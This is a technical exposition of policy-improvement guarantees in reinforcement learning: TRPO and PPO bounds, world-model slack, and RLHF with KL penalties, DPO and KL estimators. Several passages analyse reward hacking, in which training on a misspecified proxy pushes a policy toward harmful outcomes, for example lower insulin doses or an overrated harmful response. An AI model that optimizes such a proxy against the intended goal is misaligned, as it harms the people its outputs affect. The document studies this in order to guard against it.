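At $\alpha=0.01$, the old bolus calculator sets 99 doses out of 100 and the new one sets the other. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ would take in the situations that $\pi$ visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that $\pi'$ has in any one situation. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big).$$

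The first term is the gain if every situation came up as often as before. The second bounds the harm from the change in visited situations. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, $\pi'$ has not yet chosen an action by step $t$, so the patient's situation is still distributed as it was under the old policy and $\bar A$ is the right average. Otherwise the patient may be in a situation where $\pi'$ does badly. Harm not included in $\bar A$ therefore requires two actions from $\pi'$, one that changes the situation and a later one that is bad in the new situation. For small $\alpha$ this harm grows with $\alpha^2$ and the gain with $\alpha$, so a small enough step improves the policy whenever $\bar A$ is positive, even if $\pi'$ is worse in some situations.

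If $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar A=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, and returns leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, the guaranteed gain is roughly $10\alpha-19{,}800\,\alpha^2$. It is largest at $\alpha\approx0.00025$, where the new calculator sets one dose in 4,000 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0013.

Kakade and Langford also account for data error. Before each update, their full algorithm estimates $\bar A$ from fresh trajectories, and it stops when the estimate is too small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update in the run is an improvement. This guarantee takes a lot of data. With rewards and rescaled returns between 0 and 1, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the algorithm makes at most 7,200 updates, and each requires about 360,000 trajectories by Hoeffding's inequality. The learner must also be able to restart from situations the designer chooses, which usually means having a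 simulator. The guarantee covers the return from those chosen starting points, and Kakade and Langford point out that the return from the usual starting points may not improve at every update.

### The bound behind trust region policy optimization

Mixtures are unwieldy in practice, so Schulman and colleagues extended the bound in 2015 to any new policy. In place of the mixing proportion they use the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others, in the situation where it is largest:

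$$\alpha=\max_s\ \tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big|,\qquad J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

As before, $L$ leaves out any change in how often situations come up, but $\epsilon$ is now the largest advantage of any single action. In the proof, both policies use the same random numbers, so they agree in each situation with probability at least $1-\alpha$. $L$ already accounts for the first disagreement, so only a second can cause an error. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ comes from counting pairs of disagreements over a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. The version with a KL penalty follows because $\alpha^2$ never exceeds the KL divergence.

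If the first-order gain is again $10\alpha$ and the largest advantage is 1, the certified gain is

$$10\alpha-39{,}600\,\alpha^2,$$

which is largest at $\alpha=10/79{,}200\approx0.00013$ and then equals about 0.0006. At that rate, certifying a single unit of return would take some 1,600 updates, each with exactly known advantages. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, cite a later version of the bound with half the constant, which doubles both the step and the gain.

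Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, limits the average KL divergence of each update to 0.01 nats. That permits a total variation distance of up to 0.07, more than 500 times the step above. If the policy changed that much in every situation, the bound would allow the return to fall by 197. Since rewards between 0 and 1 limit the return to at most 100, the bound guarantees nothing for a step of that size.

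Larger steps often work because the bound covers the worst case for every disagreement between the policies, while in most tasks a slightly different action does little damage. TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits for simulated robots, but a related method with a fixed penalty strength never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO checks each step against the estimated objective and shortens it if necessary, because without this check it occasionally took a step that ruined the policy.

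Limiting the average KL also allows the policy to change a lot in situations that rarely come up. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that an average limit still bounds how much the return can fall in one update. The return may still fall, but the largest drop the bound allows shrinks as the limit gets tighter.

### What PPO's clipping limits

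TRPO requires a complicated computation at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler objective, and the result (PPO) became the standard algorithm for training language models with reinforcement learning. PPO reuses each batch of data for several rounds of updates and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(w\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat A\big)\big],$$

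where $w$ is the probability ratio between the new and old policies for an action that the old policy took, $\hat A$ is that action's estimated advantage, and $c$ is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2.

| Estimated advantage | Ratio so far | Value in the objective | Effect on further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | No reason to raise the probability further |
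| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Still pushes the probability up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | No reason to lower the probability further |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Still pushes the probability down |

PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. With the best setting of a KL penalty instead of clipping, it averaged 0.74. With neither, it averaged −0.39 because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task.

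Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio out of the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. All actions share one neural network, so an update that raises the probability of one action can also raise that of another whose ratio is already too high. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, even though the nominal limit was 1.2. In 25% to 45% of the cases where a ratio was already out of range, the overall update would have pushed it further out.

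Even when the ratio for a sampled action stays within the range, this reveals little about how the probabilities of other actions have changed. Suppose a dose calculator chooses among three doses and the batch contains only the first. An update can leave the first dose's probability unchanged while reducing the second's to zero, which makes the KL divergence of the update infinite.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much probability moves. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, so PPO doesn't clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved elsewhere. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the total variation distance and report more stable training.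 They see the limit on rare tokens mainly as a drawback, because rare tokens drive exploration. But if the proxy reward greatly overrates something the model rarely writes, the same limit slows the model's shift toward writing it more often.

The bound gets looser as responses get longer. For a response of $T$ tokens without discounting, Qi and colleagues derive a penalty of $2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. With 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, a change of $\alpha=0.001$ gives a penalty of about 2, which is the whole range of the reward. They also derive a bound whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the sum of the token-level distances along a response, averaged over responses. This bound can limit the size of a loss but cannot guarantee a gain, because the first-order gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same quantity, or half the penalty.

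*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) acknowledges that clipping sets no formal limit on the update, but notes that an idealized PPO still improves at every step under a general theory from *Mirror Learning* (2022). The idealized version uses exact advantages and maximizes the objective over all policies. In practice, PPO estimates advantages from samples and trains a network for only a few rounds, so it does not reach that maximum.

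### Tying the step to errors in a world model

*Deep SPI* connects the size of a policy update to the quality of a *world model*, a network that predicts the next situation and the reward. Such a model is accurate only in situations the current policy visits. In one example, the policy almost never enters a region with negative rewards, and the model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. Planning with the model would lead the policy into that region.

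Let $\hat J$ be the return in the world model and $D$ the largest probability ratio between the new and old policies. The theorem requires $D<1/\gamma$ and guarantees

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi_{\text{new}})-\hat J(\pi_{\text{old}})-\zeta,$$

$$\zeta=\bar T\,\Big(\frac{E_R}{\gamma}+K E_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

$\bar T$ is the average episode length. $E_R$ and $E_P$ are the model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next situation, measured in situations the old policy reaches. $K$ limits how much an error in predicting the next situation can change the predicted value.

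At $\gamma=0.99$, every ratio must stay below 1.0101. The last factor is 299 when the largest ratio is 1.005 and about 10,200 when it is 1.01. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the model predicts situations perfectly and its reward predictions are off by 0.001 on average. With a largest ratio of 1.005, the slack is about 30, while an episode with rewards up to 1 can earn at most 63 after discounting. Smaller steps can't bring the slack near zero without a better model, because the factor is 200 even when the policy doesn't change.

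The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, uses PPO's objective and does not enforce the limit on ratios. It subtracts the model's prediction errors from each advantage, so that clipping also applies to changes in the network's internal representation of the situation. This helped in a small maze where two similar-looking situations required different actions. PPO's network represented them identically and the policy scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and scored about 8.

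The main test used 57 Atari games with added randomness, such as a 30% chance of repeating the previous action. DeepSPI had higher aggregate scores than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same model errors added outside the clipping. Its predictions of the next situation were also more accurate. These results support the training method more than the theorem, since a good final score doesn't show how many updates made the policy worse. A variant called DreamSPI, which improves the policy inside the world model as the theorem describes, learned sensible behavior in several games but had a lower median score than the methods it was compared with.

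### Many small steps from the original baseline

If every update had a valid certificate with no slack, the final policy would score at least as well as the original baseline on the training reward, however far it had moved. If the certificates allow slack, the possible losses add up, so 200 updates that may each lose up to 0.01 can lose up to 2 in total.

All these guarantees apply only to the training reward, which the world model in *Deep SPI* also learns to predict. If that reward is a wrong proxy for the intended goal, the updates still optimize it, and small steps only make this more gradual.

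Suppose a policy gives doses that average 10 units with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy rewards using less insulin. An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can lower the average by 0.14 units, and each later update can lower it by the same amount again. The total drop is then proportional to the number of updates, while the KL divergence from the original policy is proportional to the square of that number. The last column applies Liu and colleagues' bound on the true reward, treating each dose as a single decision.

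| Updates | Average dose | KL from the original policy (nats) | Correlation between proxy and true reward needed to certify no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.86 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 4 | 0.999 |

A weak correlation is enough to justify the first update, but after twenty updates the proxy must be almost perfect. The correlation is measured on doses the original policy gave, and by then the average dose is one that the original policy gave at most about once in 400 times.

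The changes allowed by ratio limits also compound across updates. Even if PPO kept every ratio below 1.2, an action with a probability of one in a million could become nearly certain after 76 updates. Limiting the total distance requires a fixed reference point, such as the reference model in language-model training, and resetting it lets the policy drift further.

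## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

The usual method for training chat models combines PPO's small steps with a penalty on the total distance from a fixed reference, the model that training started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages.

1. Train a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. The result is the reference policy $\pi_0$, and later training starts from it.
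2. Draw pairs of responses from this model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A difference of one point then means a preference 73% of the time.
3. Use reinforcement learning, typically PPO, to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$.

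For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Some work that does this also drops the KL penalty, because training for complex reasoning often has to move the model far from its starting point, according to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026).

### The exact solution

Let $r$ be whatever reward training uses, true or proxy. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is

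$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each response's baseline probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms, which gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\ln Z$, and substitute this into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r-\beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi^*}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

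The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only at $\pi^*$. Any other policy therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for sequences of decisions in *Advantage Matching*, where a long-run value that includes future penalties replaces the reward.

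Suppose a reference model gives three responses to a prompt, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Average reward | KL from baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

Each additional point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$. That may not be enough to outweigh a large difference in baseline probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimal policy can still favor the response people like less. If the baseline gives the worse of two responses 100 times as often as the better one, and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$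 still gives the worse one 13.5 times as often. The better response becomes the more likely one only when $\beta$ is below about 0.22.

### When the result must beat the baseline

The guarantee has a two-line proof.

1. The baseline is one of the candidates and pays no penalty, so $J(\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)\ge J(\pi_0)$.
2. Moving the penalty to the other side gives $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)\ge\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$.

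If $r$ is the true reward, the optimum is therefore better than the baseline by at least $\beta$ times the KL. In the example, the guaranteed gains are 0.30 and 0.53, and the actual gains are 0.56 and 1.09.

The second line holds for any policy whose penalized objective is at least as high as the baseline's, so training doesn't have to reach the exact optimum. Since training starts from the baseline, it only has to avoid lowering that objective. But one network answers all prompts, so in practice the guarantee applies to the average over the training prompts, and responses to some prompts may get worse.

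With a proxy, the same two lines cover only $J_{R+X}$. The true return obeys

$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X]\big),$$

and nothing in the procedure limits the last term. Suppose response C is harmful, with a true reward of −2 that the proxy overrates by 4 points. The baseline's true average is then 0.10. At $\beta=1$ the optimum's is −0.31, and at $\beta=0.5$ it is −1.05, while the proxy average rises exactly as in the table. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss smaller but never turns it into a gain, because the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated under this baseline.

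### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the baseline as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. Training approximates the posterior $\pi^*$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, a standard technique called variational inference.

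This view explains why the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so the model loses its variety. The penalty preserves the relative frequencies of responses with equal rewards. Korbak and colleagues also use this view to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly, and better optimization corrects only the second problem.

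The analogy is weaker for the evidence, because the designer sets its strength through $\beta$, while in ordinary Bayesian inference it is determined by the data. Halving $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and so does resetting the reference. Training to the optimum at $\beta=1$, making the result the new reference and training again produces the policy in the table's last row. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence for any number of rounds. In its experiments the proxy reward behaved as predicted, but resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a lower $\beta$ did, so the result depended on the training procedure as well as the optimum.

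Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward has grown roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during RLHF training. If rewards under the baseline are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy's expected reward exceeds the baseline's by $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But that formula compares optimal policies for different values of $\beta$, and the policies a training run passes through aren't optimal for any $\beta$.

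### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues use the solution in reverse. If $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\ln Z$, then a policy implies a reward. Nobody can compute $Z$, which sums over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to the same prompt and cancels from their difference. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

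$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\Big)\Big],$$

where people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Training on stored pairs then needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses from the policy. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO-based methods on sentiment, summarization and dialogue.

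DPO and RLHF share an optimum if there are enough data and the model can represent any distribution over responses, but neither condition is safe to assume. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes relatively more likely, and never reaches a minimum. A small $\beta$ also makes the optimal changes very large. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-point reward difference changes the optimal relative probability of two responses by a factor of 22,000.

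*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fall below the baseline even with unlimited clean data. Its example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a single parameter $\theta$ that makes their probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The baseline is $\theta=0$, with an average reward of 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more likely, which lowers the probability of the second, the best one. At $\beta=5$ the average reward falls to 1.94. Maximizing the true reward with the penalty, using the same one-parameter model, would raise it to 2.04. The two-line proof covers RLHF here but not DPO, because the proof compares average rewards under the policy, which DPO never measures.

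Another objection, from Yang and colleagues, is that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the penalized optimum still favors the response people like less. But the substitution that leads to DPO's loss doesn't depend on which response the optimum favors, so the two methods still agree with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Their more practical point is that a falling DPO loss shows only that the policy favors the preferred responses more than the baseline did, and the policy may still give the other responses more often.

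### Estimating the penalty from samples

A language model generates a response one token at a time, so the log of the response's probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. A program can therefore subtract $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward at each token and add the score for the whole response at the end. Subtracting the average over the tokens instead of the sum would reduce the penalty on a 1,000-token response to a thousandth of its intended size.

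The exact KL would require a sum over all possible responses, so training estimates it from the responses it samples. With $w=\pi/\pi_0$, the common estimators are

$$k_1=\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac1w-1+\ln w.$$

The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ over responses from the current policy equal the KL, while the average of $k_2$ is close to it only when the policies are similar. For a single response, $k_1$ is negative whenever the baseline makes that response more likely than the current policy does. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores several responses to a prompt against each other, uses $k_3$ because it is never negative and varies less than $k_1$.

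An accurate estimate of the KL doesn't guarantee the right training signal, however. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each response and how often that response comes up, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\ln\pi].$$

A program gets only the first part if it adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, and only the second if it subtracts the estimate from the reward. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the effect of the first approach with each estimator. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches by training language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

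| Form of the penalty | Expected gradient for a single decision | Training results of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero, so it only adds noise | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ in the loss | Correct | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the reward | That of KL minus reversed KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | That of reversed KL | Stable, with lower scores |

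*Reversed KL* is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which averages over the baseline's responses instead of the new policy's. When the new policy is close to the baseline, the two divergences are nearly equal, so with $k_3$ in the reward they almost cancel and small moves away from the baseline incur almost no penalty. This may have contributed to the collapses.

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, so the most familiar form of the KL penalty in recent reasoning work doesn't optimize its stated objective. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, it would give response C a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.34. The two-line proof still applies to a single decision, with reversed KL as the penalty. But reversed KL penalizes a policy less for raising the probability of responses the baseline almost never gives. If a policy gives a response 1% of the time and the baseline gives it one time in a million, the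 policy is 0.08 nats from the baseline in KL but only 0.01 in reversed KL.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a weak penalty, $k_3$ in the loss reached about the same reward at a given KL as the correct gradient. The results differed when the policy started far from its reference, in an experiment that trained the small model to match one with 70 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues found a difference in ordinary training too. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on other subjects with one model, and by 16% and 4% with the other. But they compared runs at the same $\beta$, whereas Tang and Munos compared them at the same KL. The same $\beta$ can let the policy move different distances from its reference under the two penalties,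 so part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty.

Long responses introduce another error because a per-token loss, even with $k_2$, omits the effect of each token choice on the divergence at later tokens, which is part of the gradient. Penalizing each token by the sum of its own log ratio and all later ones includes the missing part. Token-level training can also target a different policy. Zhang shows that improving each next-token distribution separately, using the old policy's advantages, generally leads to a different distribution over whole responses than $\pi^*$.

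All these results assume responses sampled from the current policy. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch, so later updates learn from a slightly older policy's responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term lacks the importance weight that would correct for this. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), $k_2$ also no longer gives the correct gradient on old responses. Even without any delay, the software that generates responses may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Still, Shah and colleagues found that with responses 5 to 20 updates old, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both stabilized otherwise unstable training.

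The noise in the KL estimate is easier to reduce. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the KL between the two models' next-token distributions exactly at each position of a sampled response, instead of using only the sampled token, and derives a corresponding unbiased estimator of the gradient.

### Fixed price or fixed distance

With a fixed $\beta$, how far the policy moves from the baseline depends on the scale of the reward. In the three-response example with $\beta$ at 1, doubling every reward increases the optimal policy's KL from 0.30 to 1.06 nats. An adaptive rule avoids this by raising $\beta$ when the measured KL is above a target and lowering it when the KL is below. The objective then changes during training, so the guaranteed reward improvement of $\beta$ times the KL applies only if the policy does at least as well as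 the baseline on the objective with the final $\beta$.

One can instead maximize the reward subject to a hard budget, $\mathrm{KL}\le\kappa$. When the budget is binding, the solution has the same exponential form, with whatever $\beta$ makes the KL equal $\kappa$. In the example, a budget of 0.30 nats gives the same policy as $\beta=1$. Stopping an unpenalized run at 0.30 nats isn't equivalent, because the run may have made changes that increased the KL but earned little reward. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that explicit penalties achieved more proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL, but no more true reward.

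### Best-of-n without training

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ baseline responses, changes the policy without changing the model. Its probability ratio is the importance weight $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of the baseline's responses that score lower. Among the selected responses, $\ln F$ averages $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln n+(n-1)\ln F\big]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

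That is 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 5.24 for $n=512$. Ties make the KL smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, if half the responses are correct and the reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, best-of-16 has a KL of about 0.69 nats.

Since $F^{n-1}=e^{(n-1)\ln F}$, best-of-n is exactly the penalized optimum with $\ln F$ in place of the original reward and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. It approximates the optimum for the original reward when that reward is roughly linear in $\ln F$ among the top responses, as it is when rewards are spread evenly up to a maximum. The match is looser but still good for normally distributed rewards, where best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations and the penalized optimum gains 1.92 at the same KL. Knowing the KL of best-of-n doesn't bound its regret when the reward is wrong.

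### Checking that the penalty works

The most useful quantity to log is $k_1$ summed over each response and averaged over fresh samples, even if training uses a different estimator. Many programs report the KL per token instead, but 0.01 nats per token, which looks harmless, adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. The following readings suggest that the penalty is wrong or has no effect.

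| Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The KL isn't zero before the first update | Wrong reference model, or two programs that compute different probabilities |
| The average of $k_1$ is clearly negative | A sign error, or responses from a different policy |
| The averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ disagree over many responses | Responses from a different policy, or a few extreme ratios |
| A tenfold increase in β leaves the KL unchanged | The penalty has no gradient, as with $k_1$ in the loss |
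| β times the KL exceeds the gain in training reward | The policy does worse than the baseline on the stated objective |

Logging only $k_3$ would hide the second problem, since $k_3$ is never negative. Another test is to set the reward to zero and start from a model that differs from the reference. A working penalty pulls the model back toward the reference. When Tang and Munos did this in a small simulation with $k_1$ in the loss, the KL rose instead. The test doesn't detect the use of $k_3$ in the loss, because that also pulls the model back, though more slowly.

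The last row of the table gives a ceiling on the KL. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and a correct answer earns one point, the KL can't exceed 4 nats at $\beta=0.1$ without breaking the guarantee. At $\beta=0.001$ the ceiling is 400 nats, so even a correctly computed penalty hardly restrains the policy. On a prompt that the baseline answers correctly 40% of the time, the exact solution only shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, so its KL is at most $\ln(1/0.4)=0.92$ nats. A much higher KL means the model has changed in ways that weren't needed to increase the reward.

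None of these readings can detect an error in the reward, so a run also needs regular checks of the outcome people care about. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

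## Choosing the penalty strength and counting the improvement given up

A KL penalty costs some improvement even when the reward is exactly right. To see how much, let $\pi^\dagger$ be any policy the designer would like to reach. The penalized optimum $\pi^*$ does at least as well as $\pi^\dagger$ on the penalized objective, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$J(\pi^\dagger)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)\big]\ \le\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_0).$$

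If the desired policy is 3 nats from the baseline, a penalty strength of 0.1 costs at most 0.3 points of reward.

### The cost on a pass/fail task

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the cost has an exact formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the baseline succeeds with probability $p$, the penalized optimum succeeds with probability

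$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The first three columns after β show this success rate for problems of different difficulty. The last two columns are for the problem with 1% baseline success.

| β | Baseline 0.01% | Baseline 1% | Baseline 10% | KL (nats) | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 7% | 45% | 0.08 | 2.26 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 60% | 94% | 2.09 | 0.50 |
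| 0.1 | 69% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 4.56 | 0.005 |

The target policy is the baseline restricted to its correct answers. It always succeeds and is $\ln(1/0.01)=4.61$ nats from the baseline. At β = 0.5, the limit on the shortfall exceeds 1, so it gives no information. At β = 0.2, the limit is 0.50 and the actual shortfall is 0.40. At β = 0.1, the two are nearly equal.

The penalty costs most on hard problems. Training usually applies one β to all prompts, so a β of 0.2 can give a good average while the model gains almost nothing on problems that the baseline solves once in 10,000 tries. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead and solving for β:

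$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

A target success rate of 90% requires β = 0.15 if the baseline succeeds 1% of the time, 0.23 if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it succeeds 50% of the time. Checking a batch of baseline responses gives an estimate of the baseline's success rate, $p$.

For other rewards, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimum's gain over the baseline is exactly

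$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

The earlier guarantee, that the gain is at least β times the KL, includes only the first term. On the 1% problem at β = 0.2, the first term is 0.42 and the total gain is 0.59.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the gain and the KL before any training. They sample responses from the baseline, score them, and weight each by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. The weighted average reward estimates the optimal policy's average reward. Dividing it by β and subtracting the logarithm of the average weight gives an estimate of the KL. The same samples can be used for every β. About 1,000 per prompt were usually enough, but a small β needs more because a few high-scoring responses then carry nearly all the weight. If the baseline succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples contain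 no correct answer.

Their experiments suggest that a trained model can miss much of the possible improvement for reasons unrelated to the penalty. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it even after extensive tuning. But best-of-n needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt to reach the high end of the curve.

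### What a KL budget permits

The penalized solution also limits what any policy can gain at a given KL, however it was trained. Apply that solution at β = 1 to the reward $t(R-J(\pi_0))$, where $t$ is any positive number. No policy can exceed the maximum of the objective, so

$$t\,\big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\ \le\ \ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-J(\pi_0))}\big].$$

If the baseline's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the right-hand side is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, gives

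$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument to explain why reward tends to grow with the square root of the KL. A KL of 2 nats allows a gain of up to two standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

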